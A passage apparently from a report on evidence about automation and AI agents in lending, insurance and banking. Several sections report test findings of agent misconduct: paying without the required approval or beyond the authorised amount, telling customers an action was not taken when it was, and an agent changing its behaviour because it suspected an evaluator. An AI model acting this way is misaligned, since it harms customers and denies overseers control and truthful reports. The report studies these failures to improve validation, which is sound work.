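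Chan also varied participants' bonuses. According to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, some received a fixed $0.50 and others could earn $1.00 if the borrower repaid. Those whose bonus depended on repayment asked for the AI's prediction but avoided its explanation. They avoided it less when Chan presented the explanations as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographic details. A bank that rewards officers only for repayment may therefore discourage them from finding out whether a model discriminates.

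Managers can also discourage reviewers from overruling an AI. TechRadar's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice* reports on a controlled experiment by the Frankfurt School of Finance and Management and ESMT Berlin, in which people in the role of managers penalised decision-makers for overruling an AI, even when its advice was wrong. An officer who expects this has good reason to approve a recommendation she doubts, and she can blame the model if it turns out badly.

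### Where the results conflict

Experiments disagree on whether people follow AI too much or too little. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment largely ignored the AI. But *The Overreliance Trap*, a summary by the software vendor OwnYourAI of a study on screening job applicants, reports that 528 people reproduced the racial bias in a language model's recommendations nearly perfectly. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment on college admissions in which arbitrary changes in an algorithm's predictions barely affected experts' decisions.

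The circumstances explain some of this. The Joint Research Centre asked participants to state their preferences in advance and told them when the AI might discriminate, which probably encouraged independence. The admissions experts were doing their normal work and had their own professional standards. However, their resistance to arbitrary changes does not prove that they would recognise a wrong prediction, because someone who never looks at the algorithm's output would be just as resistant.

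The *International AI Safety Report* concludes that the size of automation bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. A bank therefore cannot apply a value of d or f from a published experiment to its own officers, but it can use the experiments to choose which features of its review process to test.

### From experiments to daily work

Most of these tasks are short. An experiment with fifty decisions in about an hour cannot measure how a reviewer's attention or skill changes after six months of approving nearly everything. The stakes are also low. A wrong decision cost Dreyfuss and Hoong's specialists 10 cents, whereas a bad loan can cost a bank thousands of pounds and damage the loan officer's reputation.

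Participants in the online experiments knew that researchers would examine their answers, which probably made them more careful than a clerk whose approvals nobody checks. But they could not ask a colleague or request another document. It is hard to say which difference matters more, and the answer probably varies between banks.

The AI was often simpler than what banks can now buy. The Joint Research Centre's models, for example, were trained on data from only 528 people. This matters less for credit scoring, where many lenders still use models similar to Dreyfuss and Hoong's. It matters more for agents, because the AI in these two experiments produced grades, probabilities or yes-or-no answers. A language model can also write a fluent argument for a wrong decision, and an agent may have taken 20 steps before a person sees the case.

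One registered trial would come closer to current practice. *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking* describes a plan to train popular general-purpose AI models on a bank's past lending data and give randomly chosen loan officers access to the resulting assistant. In their regular credit screening, the officers could ask the assistant for advice before making the final decision themselves.

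## Field studies of automated lending and insurance

Lenders' own records show what happened to real loans over months or years, which experiments on reviewers cannot. But lenders normally give the easy applications to the machine, so automated loans may default less often simply because they were safer to begin with. The best field studies avoid this problem by assigning the decision-maker at random, or nearly at random.

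### Car loans assigned at random

One of the ten largest car lenders in the United States introduced an automated underwriting system in 2013. Each application had an equal chance of going to the system or to a human underwriter. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, analysed about two million applications from 4,000 dealerships. About 140,000 of these applications became loans.

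Human-underwritten loans earned a profit of 26.4%, and the machine's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, a 10.2% improvement. The machine's loans were also 1.6 percentage points less likely to default, a 6.8% reduction, which implies that roughly 235 of every 1,000 human-underwritten loans defaulted, compared with about 219 of the machine's. Interest rates on the machine's loans were 0.44 percentage points higher, so some of the extra profit came from customers paying more.

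Part of the gap had to do with incentives. For high-risk borrowers, the lender required an exception and a higher interest rate on loans above 125% of the car's value. Lenders compete for the loans that dealers offer, and an underwriter who wanted to win more of them could offer a risky borrower a good price just below that limit. Human underwriters did make more loans there, at lower rates and to riskier borrowers. After three years, the default rate on loans just below the limit was 8 percentage points lower for the machine's loans than for those made by human underwriters.

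The final version of *Rise of the Machines*, published in 2025, reports that human underwriters and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. As loans became riskier and more complex, the underwriters' results got worse while the machine's stayed fairly stable. This evidence, from one lender, raises doubts about automating the easy cases and sending the hard ones to staff.

The experiment compared a machine with people who made the decisions instead of the machine. It therefore cannot show how many of the machine's errors a reviewer would have caught, or how many of its correct decisions a reviewer would have wrongly overturned.

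### Lenders who could adjust the score

A second experiment gave people more control over a model's output, and the results improved. The participants were suppliers that lend to business customers by letting them pay later. They subscribed to Credit2B, whose neural network predicts whether a customer will pay on time and recommends a credit limit. In late 2018, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, randomly gave half of 428 such lenders an on-screen slider to raise or lower the recommended limit and told them to use their "expertise and private information". The other half saw only the recommendation.

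Among lenders with the slider, the gap between the credit they gave and the credit the model recommended grew by 18% more than in the control group. These lenders made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, often for customers with weaker scores, and did not lend more in total. Over the next two months, the share of their lending that went from current to overdue fell by 13% more than in the control group, and fewer of their loans were likely to end up with a collection agency.

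The whole benefit came from privately held customers with no social media accounts, about which the model had little information. The slider made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private firms with social media accounts. Payment performance got worse among customers with many suppliers competing for their business. The lenders may have accepted that risk deliberately, since their sales orders rose by 68% more than the control group's. That is a very large effect for two months, and the order data came mainly from customers' own reports and projections. In the published version, Costello and colleagues again report lower credit risk and higher sales orders for lenders with the slider.

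"Default" here mostly meant paying up to 30 days late, which is much less serious than a loss on a car loan. The control group also did not follow the machine automatically. Before the experiment, the credit that lenders gave differed from the recommended limit by 62% on average, so the experiment compared more discretion with less. It followed the loans for only two months. One of the three researchers sat on Credit2B's advisory board, and the team had not registered in advance which groups of borrowers it would compare.

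A difference in information can reconcile the two experiments. A supplier learns about its customers by taking their orders, visiting their premises and hearing about their plans. A car-loan underwriter mostly has the application and the credit report, which are also available to the machine. The loan specialists who made an AI's results worse in the laboratory likewise had little information that the AI lacked.

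*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examined loans at a small-business lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang, where officers made the final decision after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they used more soft information, meaning knowledge that doesn't fit in a database field, such as an impression of how well a shop is run. They added less when their interests conflicted with the company's. According to slides for the study, *The value of Man in AI and Man*, officers made all the lender's decisions until 2020, and then the AI made them alone until mid-2023, when the company brought the officers back. The company evidently thought it had lost something by removing them, but this history doesn't prove that it had, because China's economy also changed a great deal over those years.

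A lender's instructions to its officers may also matter. In Lu's field experiment, encouraging officers to question the AI made their decisions more accurate and fairer, according to Arizona State University.

### Pandemic loans and racial disparities

Automation can also change who gets a loan, even where no model predicts default. In 2020 and 2021 the US government's Paycheck Protection Program lent more than $800 billion to small businesses through private lenders. Each loan was a fixed percentage of the business's payroll, and the government guaranteed the full amount. Lenders had no credit risk to assess, but some received at least 100 times their usual number of applications and had to choose whom to serve first.

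In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) used names and locations to predict the race of the owners behind 4.2 million of these loans. Black-owned firms received 26.5% of the loans made by fintech lenders, the most automated group, but only 3.3% of those made by small banks. This comparison alone proves little, because different firms may have applied to different lenders.

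Two further tests are more convincing. Some small banks handed application processing to a software provider partway through the programme. The share of their loans going to Black-owned firms, previously 4.4%, rose by 6 percentage points compared with similar banks that did not automate. The increase was still 4.3 points after controlling for loan size, location and other features of the firms. Automation made small loans cheaper to process and helped banks serve areas where they had no branches, which explains part of the rise. The effect was larger in places with more racial animus, measured for example by biased internet searches, which suggests that automation also gave staff less opportunity to discriminate.

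The second test used about 280,000 completed applications that an online marketplace had routed to lenders almost at random. When an application went to a fintech lender, the owner's race made no difference to the chance of getting a loan from that lender. Black-owned firms whose applications went to a conventional lender were 3.9 percentage points less likely to get a loan from that lender and 5.8 percentage points more likely to get no loan under the programme from any lender.

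This is strong evidence that staff can introduce errors that software avoids, but it concerns software that takes in applications and verifies payrolls. Credit scores raise a different problem. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, finds that the government's automated mortgage systems were less likely to approve minority applicants than white applicants, even though the systems do not use race. Minority applicants tended to have lower credit scores and higher debts. These and other observable risks explained most of the difference in lenders' refusals. A gap of 1 to 2 percentage points remained, and further risk factors explained at least some of it. A bank that automates mortgage decisions may therefore remove some biased judgements by staff and still refuse minority applicants more often than white applicants.

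The pandemic loans also provide little evidence about wrongful approvals. The government bore the losses, so a lender risked little by processing a false application quickly.

### When conditions changed

The car-loan experiment took place in fairly stable times. *When Models Fail* (Khoei 2025) examines what happened to automated car loans when the COVID-19 pandemic made past data a poor guide. Loans were not randomly assigned to automated underwriting, but two lenders, the finance arms of Nissan and Volkswagen, were noticeably more likely to use it above certain credit scores. At Nissan, the probability jumped by 16 percentage points at a score of 720. Borrowers who score 719 and 721 are nearly alike, so comparing borrowers just below and just above such a cutoff comes close to a randomized experiment.

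Before the pandemic, automated and human-underwritten loans near the cutoffs defaulted about equally often. Among loans made after the pandemic began, automated ones were an estimated 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within a year and 14.3 points more likely within three years. The direction of this effect is credible, but its size is hard to believe because only 2.7% of all loans in the sample defaulted within three years. Crossing a cutoff changed the underwriting method for only about one borrower in twelve, so the calculation scales up a small difference in default rates between the two sides of the cutoff, along with any error in that difference.

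Khoei's other comparison gives more plausible numbers. At lenders that automated nearly everything, the share of loans that defaulted within a year rose by 1.2 percentage points more than at lenders that used both methods. This is still a large increase, since the average across the whole sample was also 1.2%. It was concentrated among borrowers with low incomes, low credit scores or large loans relative to the value of the car. Lenders that automate nearly everything may also differ from the others in other ways, so it is harder to attribute the increase to automation here than in the comparison at the cutoffs.

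The human underwriters made smaller loans for shorter periods, while automated lending continued much as before. Relief programmes had temporarily raised many people's credit scores, and Khoei argues that experienced staff allowed for this. This explanation is an inference, because the data cover only the loans, not the underwriters' reasoning. The gap between the two methods narrowed in the following years, probably because lenders retrained their models on newer data.

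Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz (2025), in *Models behaving badly*, found that demand for loans on one online small-business lending platform doubled in March 2020 while supply collapsed. The lenders relied on models, and most cut back sharply or stopped lending. Stopping protected them from bad loans, but it left businesses without credit when they most wanted it.

### Upstart's record

Upstart is an American company whose models approve and price loans for more than 100 banks and credit unions. It regularly publishes the share of its loans that are fully automated. That share was about 70% in 2021 and, according to PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves*, 91% in the third quarter of 2025.

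Upstart's figure counts loans that involved "no human intervention by Upstart", so someone at the bank may have looked at them. It covers only loans that customers received, so it does not show how Upstart handled the applicants it refused.

In 2022 interest rates rose quickly and more borrowers fell behind on their payments. The models used by the lending platform Upstart raised their estimates of risk, so applicants faced higher rates and fewer of them qualified. Many of the investors who had been buying the loans also reduced their purchases. Both changes contributed to a fall in lending through the platform, from about $4.1 billion in the last quarter of 2021 to about $1.5 billion a year later, according to the company's quarterly results.

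The change in 2025 was milder. Chief executive David Girouard said that in the third quarter the models responded to economic signals "by moderately reducing approvals and increasing interest rates", according to Barchart's *5 insightful analyst questions from Upstart's Q3 earnings call*. A smaller share of the people who asked for a rate went on to borrow, although demand was strong. On the same call, the chief financial officer described the economic backdrop for credit as favourable. The models may have picked up an early warning, or they may have turned away good borrowers unnecessarily. Upstart's loan results can't show which, because refused applicants have no repayments to examine.

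In an amended filing for the second quarter of 2026, Upstart says it expects the personal loans it made from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2024, and in the fourth quarter of 2024, to return less than it was targeting when it made them. These loans may still make money, but four consecutive quarters below target are unlikely to be chance. A whole quarter falls short only when many loans miss in the same direction. If the model had just underestimated the risk of some borrowers and overestimated the risk of others, the errors would largely have cancelled out across the thousands of loans made each quarter.

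### Insurance claims

Insurers also publish how much of their work is automated. Lemonade, an American insurer that sells home and pet cover through an app, said in the prospectus for its 2020 share sale that its software handled about a third of claims from start to finish without staff.

An insurer chooses which claims to automate, and simple, low-value ones are the obvious place to start. If the automated third of claims average $100 and the rest average $2,000, the software handles only about 2.4% of the money paid out. If it makes fewer mistakes than the staff, that may be because its claims are easier to assess, such as a stolen bicycle with a receipt rather than a flooded kitchen.

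Comparing staff and software fairly is harder for claims than for loans. A lender learns that a loan was bad when the borrower stops paying, but an insurer usually doesn't find out that it overpaid a claim. A low complaint rate may therefore reflect overpayments rather than accurate decisions. The published share of claims handled automatically doesn't measure accuracy either. To learn which method is more accurate, an insurer would have to assign similar claims at random to staff and software, then have experts re-examine a sample from each group without knowing which method decided each claim.

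### Average error and shared error

The car-loan experiment and Khoei's study both examine automated underwriting in the same market, but they reach opposite conclusions about whether machines or people do better. Both can be right, because automation can reduce the average number of mistakes while making the worst month much worse.

Suppose 50 underwriters each decide 200 applications a month and get 5% wrong, or 500 out of 10,000. If one of them misunderstands a rule and makes twice as many mistakes, the total rises by 10. A model replaces them all and gets only 4% wrong, or 400 decisions. Once every 50 months, however, conditions change in a way the model cannot recognise, and it gets a further 2,500 wrong. Its long-run average is 450 a month, still better than the underwriters, but it makes 2,900 wrong decisions in the bad month. If the extra 2,500 are loans that each lose £5,000, the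 bank loses £12.5 million more than usual that month. A validator who looks only at average accuracy would prefer the model, but a decision about how much capital the bank needs would have to account for the bad month.

People can share errors too. The car-loan underwriters who clustered below the 125% limit all had the same incentive, so having many of them did not protect the lender. A lender that wants independent judgement from its staff has to check that they are independent, and in particular that it does not pay them all to make the same mistake.

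Many competing banks may also share the same errors if they buy their credit model from one supplier. Upstart's hundred-odd partners rely on the same model to some extent. If that model misreads a type of income, several partners may refuse the same applicant. A bank supervisor who examined each partner separately might see a hundred small exposures and miss that they all depend on the same model.

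Automation also raises model risk by removing the people who could take over. When the pandemic began, the car lenders that used both automated and human underwriting sent more applications to their underwriters, but Khoei estimates that the automated share of their loans fell by only 2.6 percentage points. Their underwriters were already busy, and new ones take a long time to hire and train. The fully automated lenders had no underwriters to turn to.

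The more decisions a lender automates, the harder it is to return them to human underwriters. If software decides half of a lender's applications, switching it off would double the underwriters' work. If it decides 91%, they would have to do about eleven times their normal work. In practice, the lender would have to keep using a model it no longer trusted or stop most of its lending. Its accounts show the saving in salaries every year, but it would notice the shortage of underwriters only in a crisis.

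### Limits of the designs

None of these lending studies can show whether lenders were right to refuse the applicants they refused. In the car-loan experiment, only about 7% of applications became loans, and the rest included refusals and customers who took a different offer. Random assignment makes the two groups of applications comparable, but the two groups of loans may still differ because the machine approved different people and charged them different rates. Comparing default rates is a fair way to measure how the lender's loans performed under each system, but the machine's lower default rate does not show that it made fewer mistakes across all two million applications.

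A lender could learn more about the applicants its model would refuse by approving a small random sample of them. If it approved 200 and 20% defaulted at a loss of £5,000 each, it would lose £200,000, partly offset by interest from the others. Many lenders would hesitate to pay that for information, but without it, a model that wrongly refuses a whole group of good borrowers can appear excellent for years.

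Firms also choose which cases to automate. Car lenders typically approve clean applications and reject the worst ones automatically, and send the rest to an analyst. A lender that compares default rates between its automatically and manually approved loans is therefore comparing easy cases with hard ones. Howell and colleagues avoided this problem by using applications that the marketplace had routed almost at random, and Khoei by using credit score cutoffs, but such opportunities are rare and cover only particular groups. Khoei's cutoffs lie at fairly high credit scores, so the cleanest evidence on the pandemic leaves out the riskiest borrowers.

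Most of the data are also older than today's AI agents. The car lender's system dates from 2013, Costello's slider from 2018 and the pandemic loans from 2020 and 2021. The systems in these studies scored applications or processed documents within a fixed procedure. An agent could make errors earlier, before any score exists. With an error like the one in Dana's case, the machine and the human underwriters in the car-loan experiment might both have received the same inflated income, and comparing them would not have revealed the mistake.

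## Tests of AI agents on financial tasks

None of those field studies covered AI agents. Researchers usually test agents in a simulated bank, where they can check every action against the right answer and a wrong payment loses no real money.

### Two simulated banks

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models on 50 tasks at two simulated banks, such as settling the sale of a truck or dividing assets among business partners. In half of the tasks, the agent received a single assignment. In the other half, it worked with a simulated manager who supplied information, approved actions and sometimes changed the instructions. Each model tried each task eight times, for a total of 1,600 attempts. An attempt counted as a full pass only if the agent met every requirement, including those for the calculation and the records it left.

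| Model (results from October 2026) | Full passes, single assignments | Full passes, with a manager | Tasks passed all eight times, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55% | 42.5% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42% | 44% | 8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 36.5% | 1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 34% | 36.5% | 1 |

Overall, the agents fully completed 41% of attempts. The ranking is uncertain because each percentage is based on only 25 tasks. Sol's 55%, for example, has a 95% interval from 39.5% to 70%. The last column matters most to a bank that would give an agent similar work every day. Grok passed 22 of the 25 tasks with a manager at least once, but did not pass any of them all eight times.

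Not every failed attempt lost money. In one equipment-financing task, 31 of 32 attempts failed to preserve part of an old review note, a record-keeping error. In five of those attempts, Opus also paid suppliers $21,320 more than the bank had authorised.

Some errors would be hard to spot from the accounts. In 27 of 32 attempts at one task, agents charged a customer twice for the same fees by deducting them from a refund and then collecting them separately. In another task, agents had to divide $40,000 among three partners. Every attempt paid out exactly $40,000, so a bank that only checked whether its books balanced would have missed the errors in 15 of the 32 attempts, which gave one partner $165 too much and the other two too little.

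The agents also made payments without the required approval. On nine tasks where Rupawalla audited approvals, agents carried out the transactions in 255 attempts and broke the approval rules in 41 of them. In 31 of those 41, they had no prior approval, and in the rest they moved a different amount from the one approved. Gemini once read that a revised request was still pending and transferred $51,800 anyway, when the manager had authorised only $43,650. The tasks required human approval, but the simulated bank's software let the payments through. A real bank can prevent this with a payment system that rejects any transfer without a matching approval.

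The agent left the work unfinished in 173 of the 574 single-assignment attempts in which it made the right main decision. A test that scored only that decision would have counted all 574 as successes.

GPT-6.1 Sol did much of the grading, including that of its own attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 graded the same attempts and agreed with it on about 98% of full passes and failures. This suggests the grading was consistent, but both models could have made the same mistakes.

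### Compliance with conduct rules

An agent's behaviour also depends on its harness, the software around the model that determines what information the model receives, which tools it can use and what checks its actions. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested four medium-sized models that a bank can run on its own computers. Each model ran in all five harnesses on the same 156 cases at a simulated retail bank, with rules based on EU law. The results, from November 2026, cover 3,120 short conversations.

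On average, agents handled between 87% and 92% of cases correctly, depending on the harness. These rates are much higher than those in *Bank-World*, probably because the cases were shorter. The model qwen3.8-flash-next handled 93.6% of cases correctly when a second copy of the model reviewed its actions, but 82.1% when it had to search for the bank's policy instead of having it in its instructions. For another model, the harness made no detectable difference. A test of whether models respond differently to the harness was inconclusive (p = 0.07). Even so, a model's published score may not apply in a bank's own harness.

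The reviewing copy cut rule violations from 9.6% to 6.4% without causing more refusals of permitted requests, whereas the self-reviewing model mentioned earlier rejected many right answers. But in cases about a customer's 14-day right to cancel a loan, agents were right about 67% of the time with or without the reviewing copy. It presumably miscounted the days too, which a few lines of ordinary code could count reliably.

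In 26% of violations, the agent took an action and then told the customer it had not. For example, it might cancel a loan after the deadline and write that cancellation was no longer possible. A validator who read only the conversation would record a correct refusal, so validators also need the log of actions. Huyut treats the 26% figure as exploratory, but *Bank-World* contains a similar case, in which an agent told a customer that the bank had released its claim on a truck when the agent had only requested the release.

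### Customer service, underwriting and trading

Agents do worse when they have to find the rules themselves. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes τ-Banking, a set of 97 customer-service tasks in which the agent must search about 700 policy documents. As of July 2026, leading models had published success rates of around 25% on a single try. When testers supplied the key documents, the best models reached only about 40%, so poor searching explains only part of the failures.

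*BankerToolBench* (April 2026) tested AI agents on investment banking tasks. GPT-5.4 scored highest, passing 16% of them. Bankers rated none of the models' work as ready to send. Stronger models have come out since, so this score is weak evidence of how well the best current agents perform.

The insurance tests are also from early 2026. *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (2026) reports that an underwriting agent decided 96% of 500 cases correctly when a second agent criticised its conclusions, and 92% without the critic. The critic also reduced the rate of invented information from 11.3% to 3.8%. The system's designers ran this test, and they intend a person to make the final decision. In *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best overall but made more errors than average when using its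 tools. An insurer that checked only the final answers would miss those errors, which could matter more if the tools changed policies or paid claims.

Trading agents are difficult to test on past data, because the language model may have been trained on text describing what happened. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites one set of tests, *Profit Mirage*, in which trading agents' returns relative to risk fell by 51% to 62% once the test period moved past the end of the models' training data. A lender that tests an agent on loans made in 2021 has the same problem, since the model was probably trained on text about the sharp rise in interest rates that followed.

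False information can also mislead agents. In a test of computer-generated fake financial news, 69% of the items reached the agent's decision and 26.7% changed the trade. Ren and colleagues also found that no study in their survey recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single trading decision.

### A reliability profile for one agent

All of these scores belong to a particular combination of model, tools and instructions. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a standard document for describing such a combination as a bank actually runs it. Hsu was formerly the acting head of the OCC. A profile claims that an agent works reliably at a given level of autonomy, in a given setting, for listed actions and under listed controls. One of their two illustrative profiles covers an agent that helps analysts with alerts about possible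 financial crime:

| Part of the profile | What it contains for this agent |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | The agent investigates an alert and recommends an outcome; an analyst approves it |
| Setting | Retail customers' transactions, for two patterns: splitting up sums to avoid reporting limits, and moving money rapidly |
| Permitted actions | Read case data, search transactions and policies, draft a report, recommend an outcome |
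| Prohibited actions | Close a case, file a report with the authorities, freeze an account, contact anyone outside |
| Controls | Analyst approval, read-only access to customer data, a record of the evidence |
| Minimum conditions | No attempt at a prohibited action and no invented facts, among others |
| Validity | One month, or until the model, tools, range of patterns or controls materially change |

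An alert about sanctions evasion falls outside this profile, even if the agent would probably handle it well. The minimum conditions are pass or fail, so a high average score cannot make up for one invented fact in a draft.

The autonomy level depends on what the analysts do. Hsu and colleagues use five tiers, from T0, where the agent can only read or suggest, to T4, where it acts without approval at the time. This agent is at T2, where a person approves every material action. If the approval logs show that analysts accept everything by reflex, the agent moves to T3, whatever the software's settings. This prevents a review that exists only on paper from lowering an agent's risk rating.

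Even careful analysts approve nearly everything a good agent recommends, so Hsu and colleagues also suggest deliberately inserting errors, which the software intercepts before they can do harm.

The evidence for a profile can be at one of three levels. At Level 1, the bank compiles its own documents and settings and runs no tests. At Level 2, it tests the agent in its own systems, and at Level 3, an independent assessor runs the tests. The four parts of the claim can be at different levels, and the profile as a whole gets the lowest of their levels. Even at Level 1, the bank can find a problem, for example when the policy allows the agent only to read customer data but the agent's login also lets it change the data.

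The proposal is a working draft. It does not yet show that profiles predict real incidents or settle what pattern in the logs counts as approval by reflex. Profiles also do not measure fairness or the adequacy of cybersecurity, which the proposal leaves to other frameworks, so an agent with an excellent profile could still discriminate.

### Reproducing an agent's decision

If a customer complains six months after a refusal, the bank may need to show how it reached the decision. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) examines in four studies whether a bank could do that by running the system again.

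The first study put 32 invented financial cases to four successive releases of Claude Opus over 185 days. The second release gave the same usual answer as the first in every case, but the third and fourth each differed in about three cases. All the changes were towards caution, such as "hold" instead of "buy". The cases that changed in the third release were not the same as those in the fourth, so a bank could not have told from the overall rate of change which old decisions to re-examine. Anthropic had also stopped accepting the setting that controls the randomness of the model's answers, which removed one way of repeating an old run.

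In the second study, Han used the same small language model throughout and changed only the workflow. With randomness switched off, a single agent and a chain of ten agents each gave perfectly consistent answers, but the two agreed in only 16 of the 32 cases. Changing the workflow had in effect changed the lending and trading policy without anyone rewriting it.

In the third study, which involved no language model, Han fitted a conventional credit score to real applications, then refitted it with more data. The two versions were almost equally accurate but gave different decisions on 23 of 1,937 applications. One applicant's estimated risk fell from 0.558 under the old version to 0.549 under the new one. Because the cut-off for refusal was 0.55, the decision changed from refusal to referral to staff. A bank that had kept only the new version could not have reproduced or properly explained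 the refusal.

The fourth study shows why consistency should not be treated as quality. A single agent with randomness switched off produced identical records every time for 32 real credit applications, so it would have scored perfectly on a test of repeatability alone. But it approved all 32, including 12 that had been refused under the original credit score.

The language models in the second and fourth studies were far smaller than those a bank would probably choose for lending, so their poor decisions provide little evidence of how current leading models would perform. The third study does not have this weakness, and its result applies to any score with a fixed cut-off.

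Han concludes that a bank should renew an agent's approval whenever the model, the workflow or the supplier's controls materially change, instead of waiting for a scheduled review. Hsu and colleagues similarly let a profile lapse when the agent's tools change. Han also wants banks to keep what they need to rerun old decisions, including the model, its settings, the results from its tools and the messages between agents. If a supplier will not allow this, the bank can run a model itself or delegate less to the agent.

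The main objection to retesting agents after each update is cost, since suppliers and banks change agents often. In the credit-score study, all 23 changed decisions had scores within 0.0161 of a cut-off, which suggests that a bank could reduce this cost by rerunning mainly its borderline cases. This would not work for an agent that gives a verdict without a score.

### Managing liquidity in a payment system

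Banks settle large payments with each other through systems run by central banks. Each bank must decide how much costly central bank money to obtain at the start of the day, and which payments to delay if it runs short. In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper, Aldasoro and Desai (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model three simplified versions of this problem and ran each one ten times.

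| Situation | o3's usual choice | Runs with that choice |
|---|---|---|
| The bank has $10 and owes two payments of $1. An urgent $10 payment may follow. | Delay both payments | 10 |
| The bank has $10 and owes $1 and $2. It has a 90% chance of receiving $2 first and a 50% chance of then owing an urgent $10. | Send $1, hold $2 | 9 |
| The bank owes $5 now and will probably owe an urgent $10 next. It will very probably receive $5 in each period. How much money should it obtain at the start? | $5 | 8 |

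The first choice was sensible, though extremely cautious. When Aldasoro and Desai reduced the chance of the urgent payment to 1%, o3 still delayed both small payments in all ten runs. Whether that is prudent depends on the cost of the delay, which they did not specify in the question.

The second choice was a poor compromise between sending nothing, as a cautious manager would, and sending $2, as a bolder one would. Sending either payment leaves the bank with at least $10 if the $2 arrives, but short if it does not. Sending $1 therefore carries the same chance of a shortfall as sending $2, although the shortfall would be smaller.

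The third choice was reasonable, but o3's reasoning for it was weak. In the summary of its reasoning, o3 considers what happens if both incoming payments fail and gives a 0.045% chance of having to borrow. But the bank cannot pay the urgent $10 in full if either payment fails, and the chance of that is about 1.8%. At the costs given, $5 is still the cheapest option. The same oversight could have led to the wrong amount in a case where the best choice depended on which probability was used.

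In another test, ChatGPT's agent mode filled in an online form of similar questions without help. It tended to request human intervention when it detected signs of fraud or operational trouble, for instance when a client who normally sent $1 million to $5 million asked for several transfers of $50 million.

The experiment did not use a live payment system. The o3 model is now old, although Aldasoro and Desai got consistent results from GPT-5 on the main questions. Most importantly, the experiment left out the other banks. Delaying payments until money comes in may suit one bank, but if every bank's agent does it, no money comes in and payments stop.

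### Several agents together

Similar problems can arise inside one bank. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), a paper from Santander's AI research lab, simulated 200 credit components assessing two groups of applicants. The groups were equally creditworthy, but one had little credit history, so estimates for its members were less certain. Each component subtracted a penalty for uncertainty from its estimate and approved applicants whose adjusted score was high enough.

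Suppose two applicants both have an estimate of 0.50, and the final score is the estimate minus 0.3 times its uncertainty. The applicant with a full file has an uncertainty of 0.30 and scores 0.41, while the one with a thin file has an uncertainty of 0.65 and scores 0.305. With a cut-off of 0.35, the bank lends only to the applicant with the full file. The local check tested whether applicants with the same final score got the same decision, and every component always passed. But the gap between the groups' approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points as the components became more cautious.

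The team built this growing caution into the simulation, so the figure of 41 points is not an estimate for real lenders. A single component with the same penalty would also favour applicants with full files, so having many components was not essential. The simulation is mainly evidence that a bank can choose a check that cannot detect the harm. Comparing the groups' approval rates across the whole process would have detected it. When the simulated bank monitored the gap between those rates and restricted the most cautious components, the gap stayed at about 5 points. However, the monitor had perfect information about the groups and could respond without delay.

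Agents at competing firms could also jointly harm customers without exchanging messages. Suppose two dealers use trading programs that learn from their own profits. Whenever one program offers customers a better price, the other matches it and both earn less. Both may eventually settle on worse prices for customers, although neither firm told its program to collude. In research at the Wharton School, simulated trading programs have reached collusive outcomes this way. Testing either program alone might reveal nothing wrong, and a supervisor would find no agreement to use as evidence.

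In 2026, the Bank of England raised the related concern that many firms' agents might act alike. If ten banks' agents use the same language model and read the same false report, they may all sell the same asset within seconds. Each sale could look reasonable to the bank that validated the agent, but together the sales could make the price collapse.

American mortgage lenders already rely heavily on shared systems. Han examined 24.4 million applications to 4,487 lenders in six large states from 2019 to 2023. Two systems, both owned by government-sponsored mortgage companies, handled 78% to 90% of automated credit decisions each year. An error in one system could therefore reach a large part of the market, though the lenders would not necessarily all fail together.

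### Rare failures, live permissions and behaviour under test

A bank can learn more from an agent's failures in a test than from its successes. If an agent charges fees twice in most attempts, the bank has good reason to add a control before using the agent. Grok made no unapproved payments in the 67 attempts that Rupawalla audited, but its true rate could still be about 4.5%, by the rule of dividing 3 by the number of error-free cases. At a bank that makes 100,000 payments a year, that rate would mean 4,500 unapproved ones. The evidence is weaker still because the 67 attempts covered only nine tasks.

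An agent may also have different powers in a simulated bank than in a real one. In Huyut's test, every tool carried out whatever the agent requested, whereas a real payment system might have blocked some of the forbidden actions. A live agent can also have more access than it had in the test, if its login reaches systems the test left out. Validators can check for this by comparing the agent's live permissions with those it had in the test.

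Agents may also behave differently if they suspect a test. In a trial run for *Bank-World*, Gemini considered paying a customer $204 in a single credit, but split the payment because it decided that "the evaluator must see two DEPOSIT transactions, and not one". In another, an agent described an email as "likely planted". Rupawalla removed the more obvious clues, but agents still speculated about being evaluated. A bank could instead let the agent work on real cases alongside its staff and block its actions before they take effect, though an agent that checks an account after ordering a payment might notice that the money has not moved.

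## Cases in which automation or review failed

Regulators and courts have also documented failures in live systems, including two expensive trading errors and two disputes over health insurance. The trading errors came from conventional software rather than modern AI, but the official accounts describe minute by minute what the software and the people watching it did.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

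Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges without human approval. Staff watched the firm's positions on a separate screen and could disconnect SMARS, but Knight had given them no guidance on when to do so.

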